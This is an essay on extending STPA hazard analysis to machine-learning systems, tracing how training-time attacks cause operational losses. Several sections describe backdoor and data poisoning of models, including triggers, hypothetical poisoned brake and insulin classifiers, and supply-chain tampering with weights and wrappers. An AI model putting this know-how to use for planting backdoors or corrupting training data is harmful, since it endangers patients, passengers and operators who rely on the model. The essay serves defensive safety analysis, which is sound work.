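# Tracing operational losses back to unsafe actions in machine-learning development

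## What is STPA, and what does it mean to attack a model while it is being built?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to find how a system could cause harm, ideally while they can still change the design. They have applied it to aircraft, cars, nuclear power plants and medical devices. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of accidents that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed. According to STAMP, an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a process do not keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works. Engineers using older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look instead for parts that fail and for chains of failures that end in an accident.

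The Mars Polar Lander is the standard illustration. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in their introductory STPA handbook how unfolding the spacecraft's landing legs during descent produced false signals in the leg sensors. Such noise was normal for those sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that every component did exactly what its designers intended. A search for failed components would therefore have found nothing.

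In a system that contains a machine-learning model, someone can plant the cause of an accident in the training data, long before the model goes into service and at a stage when nobody is thinking about accidents.

### The four steps

An STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or injury, a damaged aircraft, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. Analysts then work back from the losses to hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. Designers have more control over hazards than over losses. For example, a nuclear power plant's designers can do something about a release of radioactive material but not about the direction of the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the worst-case conditions.

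Leveson and Thomas illustrate the method with the wheel brakes of an airliner. One of their hazards is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. They divide it into narrower hazards, including too little deceleration after landing and deceleration during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the takeoff. They treat "brake failure" as one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, because an analyst who writes it down this early tends to overlook less obvious causes. They link each hazard to the losses it can lead to, then invert it to get a design constraint, such as that the aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a set number of seconds of landing.

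The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. In the braking example, the flight crew are near the top. Below them is the brake system control unit (BSCU), a computer that can brake automatically on landing (a function called Autobrake) and pulse the brakes in a skid. The hydraulics and the wheels are at the bottom. The crew can arm the BSCU, switch it off or brake by hand. The BSCU sends brake commands, and wheel speeds and a weight-on-wheels signal travel back up. The arrows stand for functions, not wires, and an arrow does not imply that anyone will obey the command.

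Every controller, human or software, also has a process model, meaning its assumptions about the thing it controls. A pilot has a mental picture of the aircraft, and the BSCU has a few stored variables, such as whether the aircraft has landed. Analysts use the process model to work out what feedback the design needs. For example, the BSCU must detect a skid before it can pulse the brakes in response, so it needs a source of wheel-speed data. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that has the authority to act but receives no information to act on.

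In the third step, the analysts look for the circumstances that make each control action dangerous. An action is an unsafe control action (UCA) if it leads to a hazard in a specific context under worst-case conditions. This can happen in four ways.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example from the braking system |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Autobrake gives no brake command during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it |
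| The controller gives it | Autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake gives the brake command too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The second row includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as uneven braking that turns the aircraft towards an obstacle. The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four categories are provably complete, and that any apparent fifth is a special case of one of them.

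A written UCA has five parts: the controller, the type (one of the four above), the control action, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. In "BSCU Autobrake provides the brake command during a normal takeoff", the controller is Autobrake, the type is "provides", the action is the brake command, and the context is the normal takeoff. A bracketed reference after the sentence links it to the hazard of slowing down after V1.

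Most of the difficulty is in the context. Engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe, so the context has to state the circumstances that make this one unsafe. These must be the actual circumstances. "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect because the false belief is a cause of the UCA, and analysts identify causes in a later step. "Autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision" is incorrect because it gives an outcome instead of the circumstances. An analyst also may not remove a UCA because a safeguard would probably catch it. The crew can brake by hand if Autobrake does nothing, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes they do not brake in time.

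In the fourth step, the analyst describes the causes as loss scenarios. One kind of loss scenario explains why a controller would issue a UCA. The controller may have broken down or lost power. Its control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses actions, may be wrong. Another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction. Or its process model may not match reality. In an example from the handbook, the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the BSCU is pulsing the brakes. The BSCU's process model then wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped, so the BSCU gives no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling. In a variant, the BSCU never registers the touchdown, and the analyst has to explain why. Possible causes include wheels that skim over a wet runway without spinning up and a crosswind landing that produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is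 on the ground.

The other kind of loss scenario starts from a correct control action and explains why it is carried out improperly or has no effect. For example, the BSCU sends the brake command, but the hydraulic pressure is too low. An earlier command may have put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU, or the brakes may engage but the aircraft keeps sliding. This kind also includes the reverse case, in which a faulty valve applies the brakes during takeoff when the BSCU has sent no command. Analysts need to keep the two kinds apart because the remedies differ. Better logic in the BSCU would deal with the misleading zero but wouldn't fix a hydraulic leak.

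Leveson and Thomas warn most strongly against replacing scenarios with a list of single factors ("wheel speed sensor failure", "loss of power"). Such a list leaves out how factors combine, which the older methods tended to miss.

### Adding an adversary

The analysis so far applies whether or not anyone means harm, because a false touchdown signal has the same effect on the BSCU whether vibration or an attacker produced it. Young and Leveson (2013) built on this in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, which proposed STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA to causes that an adversary brings about on purpose. They observed that safety and security specialists both try to prevent losses but had shared few of their recent advances. Security analysts usually treated the threat as the cause of the loss, whereas Young and Leveson focused on how the system's structure had allowed it to enter a vulnerable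 state that the threat could exploit. The analysis runs from the top down, and the team includes operations staff and domain experts alongside the security specialists.

Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition to cover both safety and security. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies the approach to protecting an AI data centre against a hostile state, starting from goals and losses.

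STPA-Sec requires little extra work from an analyst who already knows STPA. The list of losses may also include stolen information, but the control structure and the UCAs take the same form as in STPA. The extra work is in the fourth step, where Leveson and Thomas add a question about an adversary at four points in the control loop.

If a scenario depends on a flawed control algorithm, the analyst asks whether and how an adversary could have introduced the flaw. If it depends on feedback or other information, the analyst asks whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read it. For example, an attacker might report false wheel speeds, or flood the channel so that the true ones arrive late. The analyst asks the same question about the path that carries commands to the controlled process, since an attacker who blocks the brake command does not need to send the BSCU false information.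 Finally, the analyst considers the controlled process itself. An attacker could inject the command that puts the brakes into alternate mode, after which the BSCU's correct commands have no effect.

Thomas derives a similar list from control theory. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the system and a model of it. Thomas identifies these conditions as potential targets for an adversary.

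*Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) applies a refined version of STPA-Sec to a plant that supplies chilled water to a group of buildings. Seven years after STPA-Sec was proposed, Khan and Madnick had found no detailed published application of it to industrial control systems. One of their scenarios concerns the drive that sets the speed of a compressor motor. At certain critical speeds the motor resonates and damages its bearings, so engineers normally program the drive to skip those speeds. Staff can update the drive's frequency settings remotely, and an attacker could potentially do the same. Khan and Madnick also note that an attacker could target a controller's process model and so cause the controller to issue the harmful command itself.

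All of these attacks target a system that is already running. The handbook's question about the control algorithm concerns an earlier stage, but it is only one sentence long and, unlike the other three, has no worked example. That may be enough for conventional software, because an analyst can read the specification and the code. A trained model is harder to analyze because its weights, the numbers that determine its output, serve as its control algorithm, and they were computed from data by a training process rather than written by an engineer. To work out how an adversary could have introduced a flaw, an analyst has to ask about the data, the training run and everyone who handled either.

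### Attacks during training

Building a machine-learning model typically starts with a collection of data. In supervised learning, the most common way to train classifiers, each example also gets a label with the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights until its answers closely match the labels. The developers check the model on further examples and then deploy it to work on unlabelled inputs. Many organisations skip the early stages by taking a model that another organisation has trained. They either use it directly or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own.

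*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. Once a model is in service, an attacker can manipulate its inputs or probe it with queries. During training, an attacker may be able to access the data, labels, weights or code.

In its basic form, poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues call this data poisoning, to distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's weights directly. In a presentation on generative models, Vassilev said that poisoning about 0.001% of the data, or ten examples in a million, is enough to induce failures. The attacker also does not need much money, because large models learn partly from public datasets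 to which outsiders can contribute.

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice the drop in its test scores. A backdoor is harder to notice because the behaviour the attacker has chosen appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. BadNets (2017), the first backdoor poisoning attack, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Later triggers range from hidden patterns spread across a whole image to an ordinary pair of sunglasses.

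A backdoor therefore requires both poisoning during training and the appearance of the trigger once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. Until the trigger appears, the model can behave normally, leaving testers with nothing to detect if their examples lack the trigger.

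That interval makes STPA harder to apply. Suppose a future BSCU used a trained classifier to judge from sensor signals whether the aircraft had touched down. One company records landings and labels the recordings, a second trains the classifier, the brake manufacturer tests and installs it, and an airline flies the aircraft. In March an attacker secretly adds a few recordings of real touchdowns to a batch, all labeled "airborne" and all containing the same faint vibration. An engineer at the first company accepts the batch. In November that vibration occurs on a landing for the first time, the classifier outputs "airborne", and Autobrake does not apply the brakes. The crew may still brake by hand in time, though a short, wet runway makes that less likely.

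The example involves a realistic number of companies. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors that become possible when a developer outsources training to a firm such as a cloud provider, and others that survive when a customer fine-tunes the last few layers of a model on clean data. Leveson and Thomas include a sample control structure with development on one side and operations on the other, but their braking analysis covers only the aircraft. The UCA on the aircraft is the one in the first row of the table, but the engineer accepted the recordings eight months earlier, at a company the airline may never have heard of.

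## Why does an analysis of the deployed system miss a cause planted months earlier?

If the brake manufacturer's analysts had applied STPA to the aircraft before the November landing, they would have found the UCA and probably written a scenario in which the classifier outputs "airborne" after touchdown. Even a competent analysis could have omitted the recordings that an engineer accepted in March. The omission has three likely sources: the boundary the analysts draw around the system, the kind of information a control structure can hold, and the point at which they stop looking for causes.

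### Where the analysis begins

According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts usually perform STPA first on the operating process, which for an aircraft means the pilots, the automation and the physical machine. They do so early, to get safety requirements while the design is still easy to change. At that stage there may be no classifier or training data. The analysts then add detail as the engineers make decisions. In the braking example, they go from the whole aircraft to the functions that slow it, then to the wheel brakes, then to individual hydraulic valves, but they never examine the company that supplied the software.

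An analysis of the deployed system alone may miss little when the system is a set of conventional brakes. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root cause when a system contains no machine learning. In a system that uses machine learning, the cause may lie in the data collection, the training process or the model's architecture, and observing the failures may not be enough to reveal it. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide to known attacks by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), places eleven types of attack on a diagram with separate training and operation environments. An analysis that covers only the operation environment would leave out attacks on the training data.

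The handbook's rule is to include within the system boundary whatever the system's designers have some control over. In the braking example, the brake manufacturer chooses its suppliers and can set conditions for their data, so the data arguably belong inside its boundary. The airline has no such influence and would leave the data out.

### A diagram without dates

A control structure shows who has authority over whom and what information passes between them, but its elements are not dated. The "too early, too late" category of unsafe control action (UCA) concerns timing, but in the braking example the analyst measures it in seconds after touchdown.

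The training data also have no obvious place in the diagram, because a batch of recordings is neither a command to the BSCU nor feedback from the wheels. An analyst could draw it as an "other input", the handbook's category for whatever is neither, but only after deciding that it matters. Leveson and Thomas treat labelling mistakes as minor, because if someone draws a control action as feedback, the search for feedback problems will turn up the same scenarios. But that search does not cover an input the analyst left out of the diagram.

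STAMP lacks a timeline by design. It moved away from the older methods' chains of events because they leave out feedback loops. That seems a good trade for most accidents in complex systems, but here a chain of events would at least have shown that what happened in March came before what happened in November.

The context of a UCA may include previous actions. The alternate-mode scenario for the brakes, for example, depends on an earlier command. An analyst studying the brakes has a fair chance of thinking of that command, because it went to the same brakes that later fail to respond. It is much harder for an analyst working from a diagram of the aircraft to think of a decision that an engineer made at another company eight months earlier.

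### Stopping at "flawed control algorithm"

Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to explain any bad feedback, such as the BSCU never registering the touchdown, but they are less strict about bad algorithms. They give three general sources of a flaw: the programmers implemented the specification incorrectly, the specification itself was wrong, or the algorithm became inadequate over time. They add that the specific reasons may depend on the application.

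None of the three fits the poisoned classifier well. The training code may contain no errors, the specification may correctly require a touchdown detector, and the weights have not changed since release.

In one of the handbook's later examples, from an aircraft factory, a worker drives an automated vehicle towards an obstacle. The vehicle's scanners detect the obstacle, but the vehicle fails to stop. The handbook lists "software coding errors" as one of the causes. The scenario stops there, without explaining who made the errors or why testing missed them.

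Every cause has causes of its own, so an analysis has to stop somewhere. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to add detail until they can identify fixes. That is sensible advice, but with a poisoned model, analysts can identify fixes before they reach the original cause. "The classifier outputs 'airborne' because training left it with a flaw" already suggests two fixes: retraining the classifier, or checking its output against the weight-on-wheels signal. Retraining on the same recordings would reproduce the backdoor. The check might well save the aircraft, but under either fix the first company would go on accepting batches as before. The handbook's one-sentence question about an adversary takes the analyst further, but it does not cover when the flaw got in or whose decision let it through.

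### How often analysts model development

To find out what analysts do in practice, Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "STPA" or "STAMP" together with a term for learning-enabled systems, robotics and autonomous systems, or machine learning. They excluded papers that were not in English, were shorter than four pages, duplicated another version or could not be retrieved, which left 144. They then removed papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, leaving 59, and read these more closely to find the 31 that combined STPA with learning, published between 2015 and 2023.

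In 29 of the 31 papers, the analysts modelled only operation. The two that modelled development, by Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018) and by Kaneko, Yoshioka and Sasaki (2020), both concerned autonomous vehicles. They were also among only five papers that dealt with security as well as safety. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because someone looking for an attacker has more reason to ask who handled the data.

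The survey is decent evidence that analysts habitually leave out development, but weaker evidence that this does harm, because it counts what they modelled rather than the causes they missed. Some of the systems, such as automatic cranes and a robotic flight simulator, may depend little on training data, in which case leaving out development was reasonable. Qi and colleagues also proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for development, so they had some incentive to find a gap.

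Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2023, but the habit shows signs of weakening. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a guideline for applying STPA to AI, and reports that the method can detect sources of harm in both development and operation. It also argues against analyzing the model, the development team and the user separately. *RL-STPA* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It starts from the premise that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a learned control policy.

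Security specialists now mention the problem routinely. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a slide presentation from its Software Engineering Institute, lists poisoned training data among the attack surfaces that traditional systems of software and machinery did not have. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) warns that such data can corrupt a model's behaviour months later. These mentions do not show how many analysts now include the development side in their diagrams, and a method published after the survey can still leave it out.

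### What SAM finds in a medical device

*SAM* (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, a partly automated way to apply STPA-Sec to medical devices that use machine learning. It concentrates on the device in use with good reason, because patients and clinics often assemble these systems themselves. The software company therefore cannot know which glucose meter or router will supply its data.

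SAM begins with a template control structure, which Hallajiyan and colleagues drew up from descriptions of 20 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The template has six elements: the patient, a sensor, an actuator, a medical practitioner, an interface device such as a phone, and a machine-learning model as the controller. The analyst adapts the template to a particular device and lists the technologies that connect its parts. SAM then looks up known flaws in those technologies in a public database, and a language model describes how an attacker could use each flaw to feed the controller false data.

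They tried it on two products: d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses from blood glucose readings, and ABMD, which measures bone density from CT scans. They identified six points of vulnerability in d-Nav and nine in ABMD. In their d-Nav scenario, the hazard is hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) and the unsafe action is injecting too much insulin. An attacker exploits a known Wi-Fi flaw to get onto the patient's network and alters the glucose readings on their way to the cloud. The model then recommends the wrong dose, and the patient or a caregiver sets the pump accordingly.

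This result is useful because it connects a flaw in one company's networking equipment to an injury caused through another company's pump. Neither company would probably find that connection by examining only its own product. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked the generated steps by hand and judged 84% to 96% of them correct, depending on the device and the language model, but they tested only one scenario per device.

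In every scenario, however, the model is sound and the attack comes from outside it. Hallajiyan and colleagues assume that the model runs in a secure cloud environment. They name problems with training data as a common cause of wrong predictions, but consider only false data that arrives while the device is in use and describe failures in the machine-learning lifecycle as "beyond our scope".

Someone could instead have poisoned an insulin model's training records so that it recommends too much insulin after a particular pattern of meals. In that case, the glucose readings are accurate and nobody has tampered with the network. The hazard, the unsafe action and the patient's overdose are the same as in the d-Nav scenario, but an analyst who checks every entry point on SAM's diagram will find nothing wrong.

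The successor, SAMD, has the same limit. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies it to five devices. The software retrieved 165 known vulnerabilities and selected 57 as usable for injecting false data, of which a manual check confirmed 36. The paper presents SAMD as a tool for the whole device lifecycle because a manufacturer can run it at any stage, for instance again after release when new flaws come to light, but it still models the device in use. Adding a component for the training data to that model would not be enough to reveal a poisoned batch on one company's server, because SAMD searches a database of publicly reported flaws, and the batch has no entry there.

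### Does STPA already allow for this?

A defender of STPA can reply that all of this reflects how people use the method rather than what it permits. Leveson and Thomas say only that analysts usually look at the operating process *first*. Their sample control structure includes development, and for flight tests they add a third structure between development and operations, noting that a test programme can bring its own hazards. They also spend a chapter applying STPA to an engineering company. Some of the requirements they derive would suit a supplier of training data well, such as having an independent authority, rather than the project manager, decide whether a project has passed a milestone, and having the company oversee the quality and safety of its subcontractors' products.

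The reply succeeds on the question of scope. Two of the papers in the survey had already modelled both sides, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) goes further by applying STPA to the tools of safety engineering. It analyses software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the gate through which reports leave and the engineer on call. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and two documents silently attributed to different versions of the model. Analysts who can draw a control structure for such a tool can also draw one for a company that labels recordings.

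The reply is weaker on the other two points. The engineering company in the handbook wants to deliver on time, within budget and to its customers' satisfaction, and Leveson chose that example specifically to show STPA applied to something other than safety. It gives little help to someone who needs to connect "the engineer accepts the batch" with "the aircraft does not slow down". Engineers following the handbook would trace a safety flaw discovered during system integration back to the development process. That is the right direction, but somebody has to discover the flaw first, and a dormant backdoor can pass through integration unnoticed. Analysts can therefore use the method for the longer analysis, but they have no clear rule for when to do so.

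Some analysts could not carry out the longer analysis even with such a rule. Working from public documents, Hallajiyan and colleagues could not determine exactly which machine-learning technique either d-Nav or ABMD used. An outsider who cannot find out what kind of model a device contains is unlikely to find out who labelled its training data. The manufacturer can ask its suppliers and make their answers a condition of the contract, so the longer analysis has to start with the manufacturer.

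## How are the development and operations control structures joined?

A manufacturer that wants to analyze both sides can start from a general diagram in Leveson's account of STAMP. The left half shows the development structure, which covers the people and tools that design, build and test a product. The right half shows the operations structure, which covers the people and machines that use it. Legislatures are at the top of both halves, followed by regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts, and then company management. On the left, control continues down through project managers to designers and manufacturing. On the right, it continues through operations managers to the operating process, which includes human and automated controllers, actuators and sensors.

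Leveson linked the development and operations structures because neither can make a product safe alone. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only development, but safety in flight also depends on how the airline operates the aircraft. The manufacturer therefore has to tell airlines which operating conditions it assumed in its safety analysis and which procedures are safe. The airlines report back on how the aircraft performs over its life. A small region between the two structures covers maintenance and evolution. Software revisions and replacement hardware pass through it to the operating process, and problem reports and change requests come back.

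Most of what crosses this diagram is knowledge about the product, but the diagram also needs to include the things that developers make and controllers later use. The United States once lost a Milstar satellite and the Titan/Centaur launch vehicle carrying it because of a typing error in a load tape, the data from which the flight computer calculated its attitude commands. The tape was in effect part of the software's process model. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was. A line on a diagram from the tape's makers to the flight computer might have prompted someone to ask who was testing it.

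An artefact is something that people make in development and that the deployed system uses later. Examples include the load tape, datasets, model weights and configuration files. The handover is the passage of an artefact from the development structure to the operations structure.

### A test stage between design and use

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) replaces Leveson's maintenance region with a full test stage. This MIT doctoral thesis examines how the US Air Force tests new aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base. The revised diagram has three columns, for design, testing and field use, each with its own management at the top and its own operating process at the bottom.

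Montes argues that more than the physical product must move from one column to the next. Designers also give the testers their control structure, their STPA results, the reasons for their design choices and a list of the behaviour they could not predict. The testers correct this material and pass it on to the field users, and problem reports go back the other way. Because all three groups work on the same model in the same format, a tester can show a designer which assumption turned out to be wrong.

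Testers cannot reuse the designers' control structure unchanged, because testing adds instruments, targets and special procedures to the system. Montes tells testers to keep asking how the system under test differs from the one customers will use. They can't remove every difference. Test pilots can train themselves to fly like less experienced pilots, but Montes found few comparable techniques for imitating how a novice supervises automation or makes decisions. Assumptions about such behaviour remain provisional until field users confirm them.

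The touchdown classifier in the braking example has the same problem. Its developers assume that the test recordings are similar enough to real landings. Under Montes's scheme, they would pass this assumption on to the airline with the classifier instead of dropping it at release. The airline still would not know about the backdoor, but it would know what kinds of landing the tests had covered.

Montes's thesis is not about machine learning, however, and it has no separate place for training data. An analyst who uses the three columns for the classifier still has to add the company that recorded the landings and the company that trained the model.

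### Designs for machine learning

Analysts who have extended STPA to machine learning disagree about whether to draw one diagram or several. Qi and colleagues draw one in DeepSTPA. Its horizontal axis follows the lifecycle from left to right, through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Its vertical axis shows the developers' activities and the model's functions in increasing detail, down to the individual layers of a neural network.

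They applied it to a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system learns in simulation, so the first stage contains a reward function (the rule that scores the model's behaviour) and a set of simulated scenarios instead of a dataset. The developers pass these to the training stage, then evaluate the trained model and install it in the car. An analyst who finds a problem in the installed component can follow the lines back to the reward function.

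Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, who developed the PHASE guideline, chose several smaller diagrams. They studied a Dutch tool that warns of sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian insulin controller for an artificial pancreas, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They drew three system boundaries for each, making nine diagrams. Each boundary surrounds a process that somebody can control, such as collecting data or using the finished tool. A boundary around the model alone would have been less useful, because the developers had little control over what it learned. Shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so an analyst can follow a problem in the hospital's data to an injured infant.

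Small diagrams are easier to draw, and the team that runs each process can check its own, but the connections between the diagrams need separate attention. Rismani and colleagues found that model developers often use datasets that another group collected at another time, with no feedback between the two groups. Someone who checked each diagram separately could easily miss that gap.

Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, placed 13 small control structures inside one overall diagram that shows tuning, evaluation and use together. Their system, at the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, scans managers' weekly reports and flags problems that may affect several customers. In one of the 13 structures, a developer sets criteria for tuning the model and sees the training results. In another, the chief engineer's office trains managers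 to report bad news and monitors how many negative items they submit. An analysis of a language model could easily overlook this second loop, which matters because the model cannot flag a problem that no manager has written down.

Crombie and Byrne also list a backdoor in an open-source model as a hazard. Under the handbook's rules, it is a cause rather than a hazard because it concerns one component. They propose scanning the model for security problems and monitoring the system in use. The diagram starts with the designers who select the tool, so the analysis covers the choice of an open-source model but not the people who originally trained it.

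In most of these diagrams, development is finished before use begins. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) instead treats data scientists as controllers of an application that people are already using. Its example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and the data scientists can upgrade or downgrade the chatbot's language model or change its prompts. The existing application had few safeguards, so Hong and colleagues designed most of the control structure themselves, with suggestions from a language model. The structure is therefore a proposal, not a description of how a real team works. This arrangement suits online software, which its makers can change at any time, better than aircraft, whose manufacturers cannot easily replace a braking component between flights.

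| Design | What crosses into operation | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson | Operating assumptions, procedures, software revisions | Problem reports, change requests |
| Montes | The product, its control structure, STPA results and open questions | Problem reports, corrected assumptions |
| Qi and colleagues | The evaluated model | New data for training later models |
| *From Silos to Systems* | Datasets and models, passing between separate boundaries | Test results and user feedback, where a link exists |
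| Hong and colleagues | New model versions and prompts | User feedback and monitoring data |
| Crombie and Byrne | A tuned and evaluated model | Checks on the model's inputs and results |

In Leveson and Montes, development sends operations the product along with knowledge about it. In the machine-learning designs, development sends mostly the model, so the model's users may never learn what its developers assumed. The last column mixes reports that people read with data used in the next training run.

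### Is a handover a command?

Qi and colleagues use the same solid line for commands and for data, so their diagram shows the passage of a model to the next stage as a control action. The handbook points the other way. According to Leveson and Thomas, the power to influence a component is not enough to count as control. A controller acts on purpose to achieve a goal, and usually has authority over the thing it controls and supervises it. The engineer who accepts a batch of recordings influences Autobrake but has no authority over it and may not know which aircraft it flies on. (The attacker who poisoned the batch comes closer to controlling the aircraft, having at least a purpose there.)

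The handover of a model fits best in the handbook's "other input" category, and an analyst can draw it as a horizontal arrow. The decision to release the model belongs in the development structure as a control action, because somebody with authority makes it and it can be wrong. If the analyst merges the decision with the handover, the diagram may no longer show who made the decision.

An analyst can also follow the data instead of commands. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) does this with a variant called STPA-DFSec. It divides each component into functions that receive, process and pass on data. Inputs and outputs replace control actions and feedback.

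One study applied STPA-Sec and its data-flow version, STPA-DFSec, to a smartphone key for a car. STPA-Sec produced a scenario in which an attacker alters the phone's software. STPA-DFSec divided that scenario into three: the phone skips the encryption but reports success, encrypts with a forged key, or uses an altered algorithm. STPA-DFSec was better at locating the faulty processing step, while STPA-Sec was better at showing which service would be affected, such as registering a phone or unlocking a door.

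The key in Yu et al.'s study contains no machine learning, and the study leaves out development errors. Their method would still suit training data, because a batch of recordings is much more like an input than a command. However, a data-flow diagram can show the recordings going into the training run, but not who had the authority to reject them. An analyst of the braking system therefore needs control arrows for the people as well as data arrows for the artefacts.

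### From controlled process to controller

A handover also changes the model's role in the control structure. During training, the model is a controlled process. Engineers choose its data and settings, training software adjusts its weights, and test scores go back to the engineers. After release, the same weights help control the aircraft.

A trained model takes on the roles of controlled process and controller one after the other, in different structures and usually under different organisations. Automation in STPA already has both roles, but at the same time and within one structure. Aircraft automation, for example, takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the hydraulics.

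The model's new role depends on the system around it. The insulin controller in *From Silos to Systems* sets doses without waiting for a person, so it is a controller itself. The touchdown classifier is only part of a controller, because it supplies the value of "landed" in Autobrake's process model, and Autobrake gives the command. The sepsis tool advises physicians, who make the final decision. But Rismani and colleagues point out that the tool effectively becomes a controller if a hospital requires its physicians to use it. The software is the same either way, and its developers may never hear about the requirement. An analyst therefore has to find out the model's role from the people who use it rather than rely on the developers' specification.

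Role changes can also leave safeguards out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI systems and includes a hazard in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. The proposed constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The mismatch can arise at a handover, when a company installs a more capable model but keeps the safeguards it designed for the old one.

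Leveson calls the general problem asynchronous evolution: parts of a control structure change at different rates. In 1994, US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, partly because the fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. A correct diagram of either radio system alone would not have shown the problem, which existed only while both versions were in service. A diagram that joins development to operation therefore has to record versions as well as names.

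### A definition of the join

An analyst can combine these designs into a definition that needs only two directed graphs and a relation between them. A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows from some nodes to others.

- *D* is the development graph. Its nodes are people, tools and artefacts. Its arrows show control actions, feedback and derivations. A derivation runs from an artefact to whatever the developers make from it, for instance from a batch of recordings to a dataset, or from a dataset to a set of weights.
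- *O* is the operations graph. Its nodes are the controllers and controlled processes of the deployed system, and its arrows show control actions, feedback and other information.
- *H* is the handover relation. Let *A* be the set of artefacts that leave development, and *C* the set of controllers in *O*. *H* is then a set of pairs (*a*, *c*), each joining an artefact *a* in *A* to a controller *c* in *C* that depends on it.

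A controller depends on an artefact if a change to the artefact could change what the controller does in at least one situation. The words "at least one" matter because a backdoor may affect only a single rare situation. For any artefact, the controllers that depend on it are

*H*(*a*) = {*c* ∈ *C* : (*a*, *c*) ∈ *H*}.

The graphs *D* and *O* have no nodes in common. The classifier in training is a node of *D*. Once installed, it is part of the Autobrake node in *O*. The definition represents this change of role with a pair in *H* that connects the two nodes.

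*H* can join one artefact to many controllers, since a manufacturer may install the same weights on every aircraft in a fleet. It can also join many artefacts to one controller. Autobrake depends on the weights, the code that prepares the sensor signals, and any file that sets the threshold for "landed". The smaller items need their own pairs because they can be tampered with separately. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious developer leaves a model's weights unchanged, adds altered metadata and an altered wrapper (the code around the model), and uploads the bundle to a public platform as if it were the official release. If the analyst listed only the weights, the list would omit everything the developer had altered. Signed software packages and similar defences rarely cover templates and configuration text.

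Filling in *H* reveals two mistakes. A controller that contains a learned model may have no artefact joined to it, which means somebody has left out where the model came from. An artefact may also have no maker in *D*, like the open-source model in Crombie and Byrne's diagram. The manufacturer then has to decide whether to find out who made it or accept it without knowing.

### Valid paths

A valid path begins with a control action in *D* and ends at a controlled process in *O* whose state can be a hazard. It follows the direction of every arrow and crosses from *D* to *O* only through a pair in *H*. In the braking example, the path goes from the engineer through the batch, the dataset and the weights, crosses to Autobrake, and continues through the hydraulics to the wheels.

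The path includes the arrow for the brake command even though Autobrake sends no command in November, because the unsafe action there is the missing command. A path may also follow feedback. For example, a warning from the sepsis tool reaches the infant only through a physician, and a false test report can lead a manager to release a bad model.

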